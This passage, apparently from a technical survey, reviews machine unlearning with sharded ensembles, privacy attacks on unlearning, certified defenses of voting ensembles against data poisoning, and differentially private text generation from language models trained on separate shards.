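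This shows that SISA can fail to meet its own definition of unlearning. The attackers detected that the provider had not retrained everything, but they didn't recover anyone's deleted data.

To repair the guarantee, Gupta and colleagues add random noise to the published answers. The noise need only hide how the data were split and how training was seeded, not the records themselves. They also draw each shard independently, including each record with probability $1/k$ when there are $k$ shards. A record then appears in one shard on average, but with 50 shards about 36% of records would appear in none. Once the privacy budget runs out, the provider has to retrain everything.

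They acknowledge that the constants in their theorem are too weak to give useful guarantees in most realistic settings. In their experiments, however, modest noise during training, far below what the theorem requires, defeated the attack and reduced accuracy only slightly.

A simpler repair may be to make sharding and training deterministic. Gupta and colleagues note that deterministic methods already withstand deletion requests that depend on the model. If a hash of each record's content determined its shard and slice, as in Levine and Feizi's method, and the provider fixed every random seed, full retraining would reproduce exactly the same models, whatever people's reasons for requesting deletion. In the example with the lookup tables, both copies of a record would always share a shard, so the ensemble would be wrong about every record before the deletions as well as after.

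*Forget Unlearning* (2022) proves that even a method that satisfies the stronger definition can reveal deleted records in what it releases afterward. The paper's own guarantee for requests that depend on earlier releases requires differential privacy for the records.

### Comparing the model before and after

Exact unlearning makes the new model independent of the deleted record. It doesn't affect saved copies of the old model's answers, and someone who has them can compare them with the new model's answers to look for differences caused by the deletion.

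In *When Machine Unlearning Jeopardizes Privacy*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2020) tested an attacker who queries a model before and after a deletion to find out whether a certain person's record was the one removed. Just learning that a record was in the training data can be harmful, for instance if the model was trained only on patients with a particular disease. The attacker trains their own models on similar data, deletes records from them, and trains a classifier to recognize how a deletion changes the outputs.

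On the Adult census data, an attack that tried to tell whether a person's record had been in the training data scored 0.497 using the original decision tree alone (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). It scored 0.882 when it could also use the tree retrained without that record. The deletion therefore exposed the person who asked for it, even though the model was retrained in full, which fully satisfies the definition of unlearning.

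Chen and colleagues tested SISA with five shards and averaged probabilities, and found that the attack was weaker against it than against full retraining. They attribute this to the averaging, which reduces the influence of any one record on the final answer. More shards should reduce it further, but an attacker who could query the shard models one by one would avoid this protection.

Without a defense, the attack scored about 0.97 against a logistic regression model on a dataset called Insta-NY. Publishing only the predicted label reduced the score to about 0.55, and training with differential privacy at an $\varepsilon$ of 4.64 reduced it to about 0.52. Publishing only the highest probability left it near 0.95. A SISA ensemble that releases only the majority-vote winner therefore already has one of the better defenses, though Chen and colleagues warn that other attacks can largely reconstruct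 the probabilities from labels.

Batching deletion requests also gives the people who made them some privacy protection, since each deleted record is then one of many possible causes of the change. When the provider deleted 0.2% of the records together, the score fell from 0.972 to 0.842. But batching also reduces SISA's speed advantage.

People who never asked for deletion may also lose privacy. In Chen and colleagues' tests, the attack scored below 0.6 on records that stayed in the training data, only a little better than guessing. Later attacks are stronger. The one in *Dual-View Inference Attack* (2025) uses the model from both before and after deletion, and identifies these records much better than attacks that use only one version. *Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning* (2026) distinguishes deleted, retained and never-used records, and finds across five unlearning algorithms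 and six datasets that unlearning can put retained records at greater risk.

### Rare classes lose the vote

Average accuracy can hide large losses for small groups. *No Matter How You Slice It* (Koch and Soll, 2023) concludes that unlearning with SISA "comes at the expense of minority classes."

A likely reason is that sharding leaves some models with few or no examples of a rare class. If a class has only 20 examples in the dataset and the provider scatters them at random over 20 shards, about seven shards will receive none, and the models trained on those shards can never vote for the class. Most of the other models will have learned it from one or two examples.

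Voting can then make things worse. If each of 20 models recognizes a rare class 40% of the time and otherwise chooses a common one, and their mistakes are independent, the rare class wins a majority only about 13% of the time. For a class that each model recognizes 60% of the time, voting raises the rate to about 76%. Real models make many of the same mistakes, which would weaken both effects, but voting still tends to favor the classes that most models already recognize.

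Putting all the examples of a rare class in one shard doesn't solve this, because one model would learn the class well but the other 19 would outvote it. Voting suppresses a rare pattern found in only one shard whether it is genuine or poisoned, so it can't protect against bad records without also losing unusual good ones.

Bourtoule and colleagues also warned that sorting records by likelihood of deletion could make a model's predictions less fair to people it already treats badly. Those people may be more likely to ask for deletion, so sorting could group their records in a few small shards.

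Providers can reduce the harm by using fewer shards or by starting from a pretrained model that needs fewer examples of each class. *SAFE* (Dukler, Bowman and colleagues, 2023) instead links shards in a graph and lets each model also train on data from connected shards. Each model then has more examples to learn from, but deleting a record can require retraining several models instead of one.

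## 2020 to 2026: proofs that a few poisoned records cannot change a classifier's answer

Voting suppresses patterns that appear in only a few shards. This hurts rare classes, but it also lets us prove that a small number of poisoned records can't change an answer. Levine and Feizi gave the simplest such proof in 2020 for Deep Partition Aggregation (DPA), which assigns records to shards by a hash and takes a majority vote without added noise. Later researchers have mostly tried to prove more from the same kind of vote, or to work out how much poisoning any defense could withstand.

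### From vote margin to certificate

Inserting or deleting one record can switch at most one vote, which narrows the margin by at most two, so $r$ changes narrow it by at most $2r$. The winner stays ahead if at least one vote of its lead remains, so a margin of at least $2r + 1$ guarantees that $r$ changes cannot alter the answer.

In the running example, 30 models vote for A, 12 for B and 8 for C, so the margin is 18. Eight changes leave A at least two votes ahead. Nine could produce a tie at 21. The certified radius is therefore 8, or 9 if the system breaks ties in A's favor. Levine and Feizi break ties by a fixed order of the classes, which gives the general formula

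$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{n_A - \max_{c \neq A}\,(n_c + t_c)}{2} \right\rfloor$$

where $n_c$ is the number of votes for class $c$, and $t_c$ is 1 if a tie between A and $c$ goes to $c$ and 0 if it goes to A.

Developers can rely on this guarantee without knowing whether their training data are already poisoned. If the vote has a radius of 8, every training set within eight changes of the one they used gives the same answer. If an attacker made no more than eight changes, the clean set is one of these, so the poisoning did not change the answer.

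Since an edited record counts as one deletion and one insertion, a radius of 8 or 9 covers only four edits. Even this guarantee depends on assigning each record to a shard by its own hash. If one insertion could move other records to different shards and change all 50 shards, no margin would be large enough to certify anything.

The certificate holds even if an attacker knows the hash and aims poisoned records at particular shards, because the proof already assumes that every poisoned record reaches a different shard and flips a vote there. Aiming seems easy when the hash is the sum of pixel values, since changing one pixel slightly moves an image to another shard. In *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, Wang and Feizi (2023) suggest making it harder by multiplying each pixel by a secret random weight before adding.

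The certificate also covers backdoors, because it applies to each input with or without a trigger. If a picture of a stop sign with a sticker on it gets a margin of 18, eight poisoned records can't have changed the answer. The sticker might still confuse models trained on clean data.

No radius can exceed about half the number of shards. Even if 50 shard models vote unanimously, changing 25 of their votes could produce a tie. A larger radius requires more shards, which leaves each model with less data to learn from.

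### The first results

Levine and Feizi tested DPA on three image tasks. MNIST has 60,000 training images of handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 has 50,000 small photographs in 10 categories, and GTSRB has about 39,000 pictures of German traffic signs in 43 classes. They measured certified accuracy, the share of test images that the ensemble classifies correctly with a radius of at least $r$. The last column gives the number of insertions or deletions at which certified accuracy falls to 50%.

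| Task | Shards | Images per shard | Accuracy of one shard model | Accuracy of the vote | Changes that half the test images withstand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 50 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 20 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 1,000 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 200 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 50 | 23.2% | 44.5% | none |
| GTSRB | 50 | 784 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 |
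| GTSRB | 100 | 392 | 35.6% | 55.9% | 4 |

Digits are so easy to learn that a network trained on 20 of them is right about half the time, and 3,000 such networks together are right 93% of the time. For half the test images, the combined answer is guaranteed to stay the same after up to 509 changes to the training set, or 0.85% of it. On CIFAR-10, the same method guarantees this for half the images after only nine changes, less than 0.02% of the training set, and accuracy without an attack is only 70%. Adding shards lowers both the accuracy and the number of changes tolerated, because the models become too inaccurate to agree.

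The certificates are much larger if the attacker can change only labels. In the variant where all models learn from the unlabeled images, Levine and Feizi sort the images without using their labels and assign them to shards in that order, so a flipped label stays in its shard and counts as one change. With 1,000 shards on CIFAR-10, predictions for half the test images withstood 392 flipped labels, and accuracy was 89%. With 50 shards, predictions for half the images withstood 25 flipped labels, the most that 50 votes allow.

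Differential privacy also limits the effect of a few poisoned records, but its bound weakens quickly as the number of poisoned records grows. Jia, Cao and Gong (2020), in *Intrinsic Certified Robustness of Bagging against Data Poisoning Attacks*, compared it with their own voting method on the MNIST digits 1 and 7. With 50 poisoned images, differentially private training with noisy gradients at an $\varepsilon$ of 0.3 had a certified accuracy of zero, while the voting method had 96.95%.

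### Random samples instead of fixed shards

Jia and colleagues draw many small random samples, with replacement, from the whole training set rather than splitting it into shards. They train a model on each sample and take a vote. A record can appear in several samples, but if only a few records are poisoned, most samples contain none of them.

Suppose the training set has $N$ records, each sample has $s$, and the attacker replaces $r$ records. The chance that a sample contains none of the poisoned ones is $(1 - r/N)^s$. Let $p_A$ and $p_B$ be the probabilities that a model trained on a random sample votes for the winner and for the runner-up. Apart from a tiny rounding term, the answer cannot change as long as

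$$2\left(1 - \left(1 - \frac{r}{N}\right)^{s}\right) < p_A - p_B$$

This is DPA's argument in terms of probabilities. The term in brackets is the share of models whose samples include a poisoned image, and each of those models can narrow the gap by twice its weight. With 60,000 images, samples of 100 and a gap of 36 percentage points, as in the running example, the certified radius is 118 replaced images.

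There are too many possible samples to compute $p_A$ and $p_B$ exactly, so Jia and colleagues trained 1,000 models and used their votes to estimate a lower bound for $p_A$ and an upper bound for $p_B$. They set the bounds so that, with 99.9% confidence, the certificates for all 10,000 test images are correct at once. On MNIST, they certified 91.1% of test images against 100 poisoned training images.

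They also proved that nobody can certify a larger radius from the two probabilities alone. For any attack that exceeds their bound, some training algorithm is consistent with the same probabilities but gives a different answer or a tie. Several later methods supply the extra information about the models that a larger certificate needs.

Whether random samples or fixed shards do better depends partly on how one counts poisoned images. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation*, by Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), compares published results on CIFAR-10. With 10 poisoned images, DPA certified more than 46% of test images and the random methods less than 40%. But Jia and colleagues count a replaced image as one change, while it counts as two under DPA. With 100 replaced images on MNIST, DPA with 1,200 shards certified 86.5% of test images and random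 samples certified 91.1%, although the two experiments used different networks.

The 99.9% confidence also applies only to a fixed set of test images. An online service keeps receiving new inputs, and Wang and colleagues point out that the chance of a wrong certificate grows with the number of inputs. DPA doesn't have this problem because its certificates are not probabilistic.

### Letting shards overlap

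Wang and colleagues improved on DPA by using each record in several training sets. Their method, Finite Aggregation, has two settings, $k$ and $d$. It splits the data into $kd$ small parts by a hash, then builds $kd$ training sets from $d$ parts each, using every part in exactly $d$ sets. Each model still trains on $1/k$ of the data, and each record still reaches $1/k$ of the models. With $d = 1$, the method is the same as DPA.

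The gain comes from knowing which models a record can affect. Under DPA, the defender has to assume that each poisoned record flips a vote for the winner. Suppose $d$ is 4, and the four models that use a certain part vote three for A and one for B. Poison in that part can narrow A's lead over B by at most six votes, two for each model that switches from A to B. If all four had voted for A, the maximum would be eight. To compute the certificate, the defender calculates this maximum reduction for every part, sorts the parts from largest to smallest reduction, and counts how many the attacker would have to poison to erase A's lead.

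With $d = 32$, Finite Aggregation raised certified accuracy by at most 3.05 percentage points on MNIST, 3.87 on CIFAR-10 and 4.77 on GTSRB. The largest gain on CIFAR-10 was at ten changes, where certified accuracy rose from 46.4% to 50.3%. The radius grew for about 38% of test images, usually by one. Accuracy without an attack stayed about the same.

These gains are small for 32 times as much training, which on CIFAR-10 meant training 1,600 models instead of 50. With overlap, sharding also loses its advantage for deletion, because removing one record would require retraining 32 models instead of one.

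### A second round of voting

In the running example, the eight models that vote for C have no effect on the contest between A and B. *Run-Off Election* (Rezaei, Banihashem and colleagues, 2023) lets them affect it by holding two rounds of voting. In the first, each model votes for the class it scores highest, and the two classes with the most votes advance. In the second, every model votes for whichever of those two it scores higher. This needs no new training, because a classifier already computes a score for every class.

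If six of C's eight supporters score A above B, the second round ends 36 to 14. The margin grows from 18 to 22, so forcing a tie takes 11 changes instead of nine.

The proof is harder than for one round because the attacker has more ways to win. They could move votes from A to B in the second round. They could also push A out in the first round by making both B and C overtake it, or take votes from B so that C reaches the second round and beats A there. Rezaei and colleagues bound the number of changes each route needs and take the smallest bound. In the example, the other two routes need at least as many changes as moving votes from A to B, as long as at least half of B's supporters prefer A to C.

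Added to DPA, the second round raised certified accuracy by up to 4.73 percentage points on MNIST, 3.14 on CIFAR-10 and 3.18 on GTSRB. Against large attacks, it often did better than Finite Aggregation with much less computation. With 250 shards on CIFAR-10, training took about 3 hours on one GPU, compared with 47.3 hours for Finite Aggregation with $d = 16$. Against small attacks, it sometimes did slightly worse, because a model's ranking of two low-scoring classes is less reliable than its first choice.

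The paper's largest gain came from an anonymous reviewer's suggestion to train several models on each shard from different random seeds and average their scores before the vote. With 50 shards and 32 models per shard, this and the second round together certified 47.6% of CIFAR-10 images against 20 changes, compared with 19.9% for Finite Aggregation using similar training compute. More than half the images withstood 18 changes, twice the number in the original DPA result. The second round added at most 3.7 points to this version on CIFAR-10, so most of the improvement came from better shard models. Halving the number of models per shard to 16 reduced the share of images certified against 20 changes to 27.5%.

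### One attacker, many test inputs

All these certificates, and certified accuracy, treat each test input separately. If 9 changes are enough to alter each of a thousand answers on its own, all thousand count as lost, even if each would take a different set of poisoned records. A real attacker poisons the data once, before training, and must use the same set against every input.

An example with three shards and three test images shows the difference. Models 1 and 2 are right about the first image, models 2 and 3 about the second, and models 1 and 3 about the third. Every vote is 2 to 1 for the correct class, so a single poisoned record could change any one of the answers, and none of them has a certificate. But an attacker who controls model 1 can change only the first and third answers, not the second, because model 1 was already wrong about it. The same holds for the other two models,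 so at least one of the three answers stays correct whichever shard the record reaches.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2022), in *On Collective Robustness of Bagging Against Data Poisoning*, calculate this kind of guarantee for whole test sets, called a collective certificate. They write the attack as an optimization problem in which the attacker chooses which records to alter, up to a fixed number, to change as many predictions as possible at once. Subtracting the maximum number of changed predictions from the size of the test set gives the number guaranteed to stay the same.

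Solving the problem exactly takes too long for large test sets. Chen and colleagues therefore divide the test inputs into small groups, assume the attacker can use the full budget on each group, and add up the losses. This gives a valid but weaker guarantee. Larger groups bring the guarantee closer to the exact answer but take longer to compute, and groups of one reproduce the individual certificates.

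In tests on four datasets, they report much stronger guarantees than individual certificates provide. The difference is slight for very small attacks. For a single change, Wang and colleagues found a difference of 0.94 points for DPA on CIFAR-10 with 50 shards, and none on MNIST. Ghitu and Wicker have since derived a collective certificate for DPA that also applies to single tokens of generated text.

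A collective certificate guarantees how many answers poisoning will leave unchanged, without identifying which ones. This is useful to an operator who worries about overall accuracy, but little help to someone who needs to trust the answer about one patient.

Chen and colleagues also used the calculation to show a weakness of ordinary random sampling. The guarantee drops to zero once an attacker can alter enough records to reach more than half the models. In Breiman's original bagging, a typical record influenced about 32 of 50 trees, so altering one record was enough. Their remedy, hash bagging, uses a hash to pick each model's training set, which limits how many models any record can reach. Unlike DPA, it lets developers choose the number of models and the amount of data per model independently. When the training sets together contain each record exactly once, hash bagging reduces to DPA's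 disjoint shards.

### How much poison any defense could tolerate

In *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022) propose that the gap between 509 changes on MNIST and nine on CIFAR-10 reflects how much data each task needs. The gap is too large for the details of the voting rule to explain. They conjecture that if the best possible learning method needs at least $n$ clean examples to get an input right, no defense trained on $N$ examples can tolerate more than about $N/n$ poisoned ones. This limit is approximate because the conjecture doesn't specify a constant factor.

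Intuitively, if one record in every $n$ is poisoned, a random group of $n$ records contains one poisoned record on average, so a learner that needs $n$ examples can no longer count on finding a clean group. The formal result concerns a single input and an attacker who knows the distribution of the clean data and can both insert and delete records. Such an attacker can reduce any reasonable learner's chance of answering correctly to that of guessing by changing, on average, a number of records proportional to $N/n$.

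Wang and colleagues prove this for three simplified tasks:

- In the easiest, every class has exactly one kind of input, and the learner only has to find out which label belongs to which. With $k$ classes, it needs a number of examples proportional to $k$, and poisoning a fraction proportional to $1/k$ of the data defeats any defense.
- In the hardest, the labels of $m$ different inputs have nothing to do with each other, so the learner must memorize each one. The same relation holds with $m$ in place of $k$.
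- In the third, each class is a bell-shaped cloud of points around an unknown center. The closer an input lies to the boundary between two clouds, the more data the learner needs and the less poison it can tolerate.

An argument about telling two data distributions apart supports the general claim. Suppose the correct answer to some input differs between two possible worlds, and let $\delta$ be the total variation distance between the two worlds' data distributions, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any one event. A learner needs a number of examples proportional to at least $1/\delta$ to tell which world it is in. An attacker can make data from one world indistinguishable from data from the other by changing about $\delta N$ of the $N$ training records. Multiplying the two quantities gives $N$, as the conjecture predicts. This is not a full proof, because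 some tasks might require far more data than telling any single pair of worlds apart does.

If the conjecture is true, DPA is close to the best possible defense. With $n$ records per shard, there are $N/n$ shards. If the vote margin is a constant share of them, the radius is half that share times $N/n$. In the running example the share is 36%, so the radius is 18% of the number of shards. If the shard models use the most data-efficient learning method available, no other defense could improve on this radius by more than a constant factor. That factor could still be large, since a defense that tolerated ten times as many poisoned records would be compatible with the conjecture.

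The practical advice is to find learning methods that need less data, and then use more shards. Wang and colleagues tried this with data augmentation, which makes altered copies of the training images, for example by rotating them or changing their colors. A better set of alterations let models reach the same accuracy with half as much data on CIFAR-10 and a quarter to a third as much on GTSRB. Wang and colleagues then increased the number of shards to match. At similar accuracy, DPA tolerated roughly twice as many changes on CIFAR-10 and more than three times as many on GTSRB.

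On CIFAR-10, defenses that classify an image by its nearest neighbors in the training set had tolerated much more poison than DPA when low accuracy was acceptable. When Wang and colleagues replaced the neural networks in DPA with nearest-neighbor classifiers, they got similar robustness, so the advantage had come from the learning method.

Like certified accuracy, the conjecture lets the attacker choose different poisoned records for each input. *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023) argues that the conjecture may therefore overestimate how much an attacker can lower overall accuracy, since one set of poisoned records may not be able to affect many inputs at once.

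### Testing the ratio on a thousand categories

Wang and Feizi turned the conjecture into a rule for choosing the number of shards. The largest number that preserves accuracy should be roughly the size of the dataset divided by the number of examples a single model needs. Developers can estimate this with little compute by training one model on a small fraction of the data, without building the whole ensemble.

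They tested the rule on ImageNet, with the photographs shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels. A single model trained on all the data classified 52.5% of the test images correctly.

| Shards | Accuracy of one shard model | Accuracy of the vote | Correct category in the top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52.5% | 52.5% | 97.0% |
| 3 | 32.9% | 35.9% | 92.7% |
| 4 | 24.0% | 32.1% | 92.0% |
| 9 | 15.4% | 23.6% | 86.9% |
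| 16 | 10.9% | 18.3% | 83.2% |

Voting improves accuracy, but not enough to make up for weak shard models, so the accuracy of one shard model is a conservative estimate for the ensemble. ImageNet can hardly be sharded by this measure. Splitting the data in three lowers accuracy by 16.6 points, and three votes can certify an answer against at most one changed image out of 1.28 million. The loss is much smaller on the easier task of naming 100 categories that include the right one. These results support the rule as a rough guide, though we can't tell from one dataset how well it predicts the limit elsewhere.

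Computing time was less of an obstacle than accuracy. A model that learns from less data can be smaller, so Wang and Feizi divided the width of each network's layers by the square root of the number of shards. Training 16 small networks took 2.9 hours in total, compared with 5.3 hours for the single large one. Classifying 50,000 images took 77.9 seconds with the 16 networks and 13.6 seconds with the large one.

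They also tested attacks that changed more training images than a certificate can cover, which is at most eight with 16 shards. They pasted a black square onto some training images, relabeled them as one target class, and then pasted the same square onto test images. With a large square and 32 poisoned images, the attack succeeded on 22.5% of test images against the 16-shard ensemble, compared with 70.3% against the single model. With a single black pixel and 1,281 poisoned images, it succeeded on 0.35%, compared with 67.4%.

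Wang and Feizi explain this by what they call poisoning overfitting. When they shrink the training set and keep the percentage of poisoned images the same, the attack works less well, because a model needs some minimum number of examples to learn the trigger. Sharding shrinks each model's training set in the same way. But with 3,843 poisoned images, the large square succeeded 99.6% of the time against 16 shards, almost exactly as often as against one model.

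### Looking inside the shard models

The black-square experiment suggests that the certificates are pessimistic. They treat each shard model as a black box and assume that a single bad record can change its answer to anything. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles Against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, April 2026) replaced that assumption with a calculation for attackers who can only flip labels.

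Their method for the ensemble, EnsembleCert, starts with the smallest number of labels an attacker must flip in each shard to make that shard's model vote for each class. It then finds the combination of votes that changes the ensemble's answer with the fewest label flips in total. This is a version of the knapsack problem, which involves choosing the best set of items under a weight limit. A computer can solve it quickly here because the number of votes is small.

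In the running example, with ties going to A, the attacker must change ten votes to make B win, so the old certificate covers nine flips. If changing each model's vote to B took five flips, the attacker would need 50, and the certificate would cover 49.

The hard part is finding the prices, since nobody can retrain a network on every possible set of flipped labels. Mohgaonkar and colleagues avoid this with a second method, ScaLabelCert. It uses a known result about networks with extremely wide layers. In the limit of infinite width, training such a network gives the same predictions as a kernel method, which classifies a new input by comparing it with the training examples. With two classes, labeled $+1$ and $-1$, and strong enough regularization (a penalty that keeps the model from relying heavily on any one example), every training example gets the same weight. The prediction for an input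 $t$ is then

$$\text{sign}\left(\sum_i y_i \, Q(x_i, t)\right)$$

where $y_i$ is the label of training example $x_i$, and $Q(x_i, t)$ measures how similar the network considers the two inputs. The examples are in effect casting weighted votes, and the attacker's best strategy is to flip the labels that contribute most to the current answer, one after another, until the sign changes. The number of flips is the exact price. With more than two classes, the method gives close upper and lower bounds for each price.

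On CIFAR-10, with one type of very wide network and only ten shards, half of the correctly classified test images withstood 219 flipped labels. With ten votes, the old certificate could cover at most five. With 1,000 shards, the number withstood fell from 219 to 173. On MNIST, it was 356 with 12 shards and 82 with 1,200.

The older certificates were therefore very loose when there were few shards, each with a lot of data. The new and old certificates converged as the number of shards grew, because a model trained on only a few dozen examples often changes its answer after one flip, as the worst-case assumption says it will. Part of the apparent benefit of using many shards came from the method of proof, which is based only on vote counts.

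Mohgaonkar and colleagues also certified a single model without sharding. On CIFAR-10, one model trained on all the data kept some certified accuracy against 1,000 flipped labels, or 2% of the training set, whereas Levine and Feizi's 1,000-shard ensemble had none beyond 500. In several comparisons that used the same kind of model for both, the single model had significantly higher certified accuracy than the ensemble. On the digits 1 and 7, a single model still had a certified accuracy of nearly 80% at an attack size where the best ensemble had reached zero. Sharding can therefore reduce the robustness a defender can prove for models that already resist flipped labels.

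This conclusion depends on the learning method. With weak regularization, more shards gave larger certificates, as in the earlier work. Strong regularization makes a model resistant to bad labels but can lower its accuracy. EnsembleCert shows how much the vote-counting proof leaves out for a given set of models. Its medians of 219 and 356 are still smaller than the 392 and 645 that Levine and Feizi reached with 1,000 and 3,000 shards and other models, even though the older figures count all test images and not only the correctly classified ones.

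The calculated number of label changes needed to flip a model's vote is exact only for infinitely wide networks. For real networks, the error shrinks as the layers get wider. Mohgaonkar and colleagues also tried EnsembleCert on networks of ordinary width, with a rougher bound on this number, and it still improved on the old certificates with a small or moderate number of shards. As in Levine and Feizi's version for labels, all the models share features learned from the unlabeled images, so the guarantee doesn't cover an attacker who can change the images or add new ones. Against that attacker, only the certificates that count votes work for any kind of model.

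## 2022 to 2026: private text from language models trained on separate shards

PATE's noisy votes and the certificates for classifiers protect systems that pick one label from a short list. A language model picks every token from a huge vocabulary, which makes it much harder to keep noisy votes both private and accurate. Since 2022, researchers have looked for other private ways to combine shard models, or for ways to make the models' votes agree more often.

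### Why a noisy vote fails on text

In the running example with 50 models, suppose Gaussian noise with standard deviation 5 is added to the vote count of each of the 50,000 tokens. If 30 models vote for the same token, a token that nobody voted for still wins in about 4.5% of draws. The models rarely agree that much on open-ended text. If five continuations are equally good and get ten votes each, a token with no votes wins more than nine times out of ten. Restricting the draw to tokens with at least one vote would break the privacy guarantee, because a single record could add a token to that list.

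Each token also needs its own vote, so in the worst case a 100-token answer has the same privacy loss as 100 PATE labels, an $\varepsilon$ of 17.6.

*Submix* (Ginart, van der Maaten and colleagues, 2022) tested existing privacy methods on GPT-2, fine-tuned on Wikipedia text. Perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing among, was 37.5 before fine-tuning and 20.0 after (lower is better). At the privacy level chosen for the tests, training with noisy gradients (DP-SGD), PATE's Gaussian vote and a noisy ensemble average all did no better than GPT-2 without fine-tuning. The two ensemble methods failed even with a budget of a single token.

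### Mixing in a public model

A language model samples its next token at random, and this randomness can partly replace added noise. Ginart and colleagues' method, SubMix, relies on this randomness and on a base model trained only on public text. The closer the combined prediction is to the public model's, the less a sampled token reveals about the private data.

SubMix puts all of a user's text in one shard, splits each shard in half and fine-tunes a copy of the public model on each half. For every token it then does the following:

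1. It compares the predictions of the two models from each shard. If they are similar, they probably don't come from one user's text, and the shard gets a weight near 1. If they differ, the weight is nearer 0.
2. It averages the weights into a single number $\lambda$ and samples the token from a mixture, with weight $\lambda$ on the average private prediction and $1-\lambda$ on the public one.
3. It calculates how much the mixture would have changed without each shard, and subtracts that amount from the shard's privacy budget. Once any shard's budget runs out, the public model answers alone.

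With a budget of 1,024 tokens, SubMix reached a perplexity of 26.9. This achieves 61% of the improvement from ordinary fine-tuning, although the figure in the paper's introduction is nearly 75%. Ginart and colleagues estimate that a useful result takes about eight times the computation of a single model.

The guarantee is weaker than ordinary differential privacy. The point at which SubMix stops depends on the private data, so stopping can itself reveal information about that data. The reported $\varepsilon$ of 2 is a Rényi divergence of order 2, and the standard conversion to an ordinary $\varepsilon$ adds 11.5 at $\delta = 10^{-5}$. The "users" in the Wikipedia test were blocks of 512 tokens, so text from one article reached several shards.

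Ginart and colleagues also tested whether SubMix would reveal a memorized secret. They fine-tuned the models on sentences of the form "My number is" followed by a random code, with so few codes per shard that each model memorized exactly one. An ordinary fine-tuned model gave a real code at least 90% of the time. SubMix gave none at an $\varepsilon$ of 100, because the two models in each shard had memorized different codes, so their predictions disagreed and SubMix shifted the weight to the public model. An $\varepsilon$ of 100 is too large to give a useful formal guarantee, so the protection came from the disagreement test and was much stronger than what was proved.

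PMixED fixes the number of tokens and the total budget in advance, so its guarantee doesn't depend on when the system stops. Flemings, Razaviyayn and Annavaram (2024), in *Differentially Private Next-Token Prediction of Large Language Models*, train one adapter per shard. For each token, the system selects a few of the shard models at random and pulls each one's prediction $p_i$ toward the public prediction $p_0$:

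$$\bar p_i = \lambda_i\, p_i + (1-\lambda_i)\, p_0$$

The method uses the largest $\lambda_i$ that keeps the Rényi divergence between $\bar p_i$ and $p_0$ within a fixed limit. It then averages the $\bar p_i$ and samples from the average. Each $\lambda_i$ depends on only one shard, so removing a shard removes one term from the average and leaves the others unchanged.

If all $N$ models take part, a total Rényi budget of $\varepsilon_G$ spread over a large number of tokens $T$ gives a limit of about

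$$\frac{N\varepsilon_G}{4T}$$

With more shards, each model can differ more from the public model, because each has less influence on the average. With longer outputs, every model must stay closer to the public model.

With 80 shards, a limit of 1,024 tokens and an ordinary $\varepsilon$ of 8, PMixED lowered the perplexity of GPT-2-small on Wikipedia text from 38.6 to 32.0, compared with 25.1 for ordinary fine-tuning. Noisy-gradient training scored about one point worse than PMixED on that text and three points worse on a set of news sentences. PMixED's guarantee also covers a whole shard, while the noisy-gradient baseline protected only single records. But a model trained with noisy gradients can answer without limit, whereas 1,024 tokens is about ten short answers. Increasing the limit to 8,192 tokens raised PMixED's perplexity by 1.6 points. At an $\varepsilon$ between 2 and 4, PMixED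 did little better than the public model.

Flemings and colleagues extended the method in *Adaptively Private Next-Token Prediction of Large Language Models* (2024), which calculates the privacy loss for each token from the models' actual predictions. The loss is smaller when the models agree, but the total again depends on the private data and the questions users ask.

### Making the votes agree

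Averaging hides how many models support a token. If 50 models each give a token a probability of 2%, the average is 2% and the token is safe to release. The average is also 2% if one model gives the token a probability of 100% and the other 49 give it 0%, but then the token may be someone's secret. Cohen, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Hot PATE*, point out that PATE's votes have the same flaw if each model samples its vote independently, because the vote counts then follow the average probabilities.

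Their remedy is to give all the models the same random numbers. For each token $j$, the system draws one positive random number $u_j$ from an exponential distribution. Model $i$, which gives token $j$ the probability $p_j^{(i)}$, votes for

$$y_i = \arg\max_j \frac{p_j^{(i)}}{u_j}$$

Each model still votes for a token with the probability it assigns to that token, but models with the same probabilities always cast the same vote. Suppose 50 models all assign equal probability to the same ten continuations. Independent sampling gives each continuation about five votes. With shared random numbers, all 50 votes go to one continuation, but it can be a different one each time, so the output stays varied. Changing one shard still changes only one vote, so PATE's noise and privacy proofs apply unchanged.

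Cohen and colleagues tested this without training any shard models. They gave one frozen model, Llama 3.1 8B, 512 prompts that each contained ten private instructions and asked for another. At one point in the text, no token ever got votes from more than 17% of the prompts when they voted independently, but tokens often got votes from more than half when the prompts shared random numbers. In an artificial task with 100 acceptable answers, sharing random numbers let the same share of votes pass a threshold eight times as high. These tests used the threshold as a stand-in for privacy loss, so they show how much easier agreement becomes but don't give an $\varepsilon$ for a finished document.

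### Private documents in prompts

Other methods prompt a model to write whole synthetic documents, such as artificial medical notes that researchers could share. The system takes a batch of $B$ real notes and puts each in its own prompt. At every step, it runs the same frozen model on all the prompts, combines the outputs, samples one token and appends that token to every prompt. Each real note goes into only one batch, so the batches act as disjoint shards.

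Vinod, Pillutla and Thakurta (2025), in *InvisibleInk*, combine the logits, which are the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities. Most of a score reflects general knowledge of language, which the model would have without seeing any private note. They therefore run the model once more without a note and limit only the difference that each note makes:

$$\bar\phi = \phi_{\text{pub}} + \frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B} \text{clip}_C(\phi_i - \phi_{\text{pub}})$$

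Here $\phi_i$ holds the scores with note $i$ in the prompt, $\phi_{\text{pub}}$ holds the scores without any note, and clipping forces every difference into the range from $-C$ to $C$. Sampling from these scores at temperature $\tau$, which controls how random the choice is, gives a total privacy cost for $T$ tokens of

$$\rho = \frac{T C^2}{2B^2\tau^2}$$

where a cost of $\rho$ limits the Rényi divergence of every order $\alpha$ to $\rho\alpha$. The developers can calculate this before generating anything. Doubling the batch cuts the cost to a quarter but doubles the computation.

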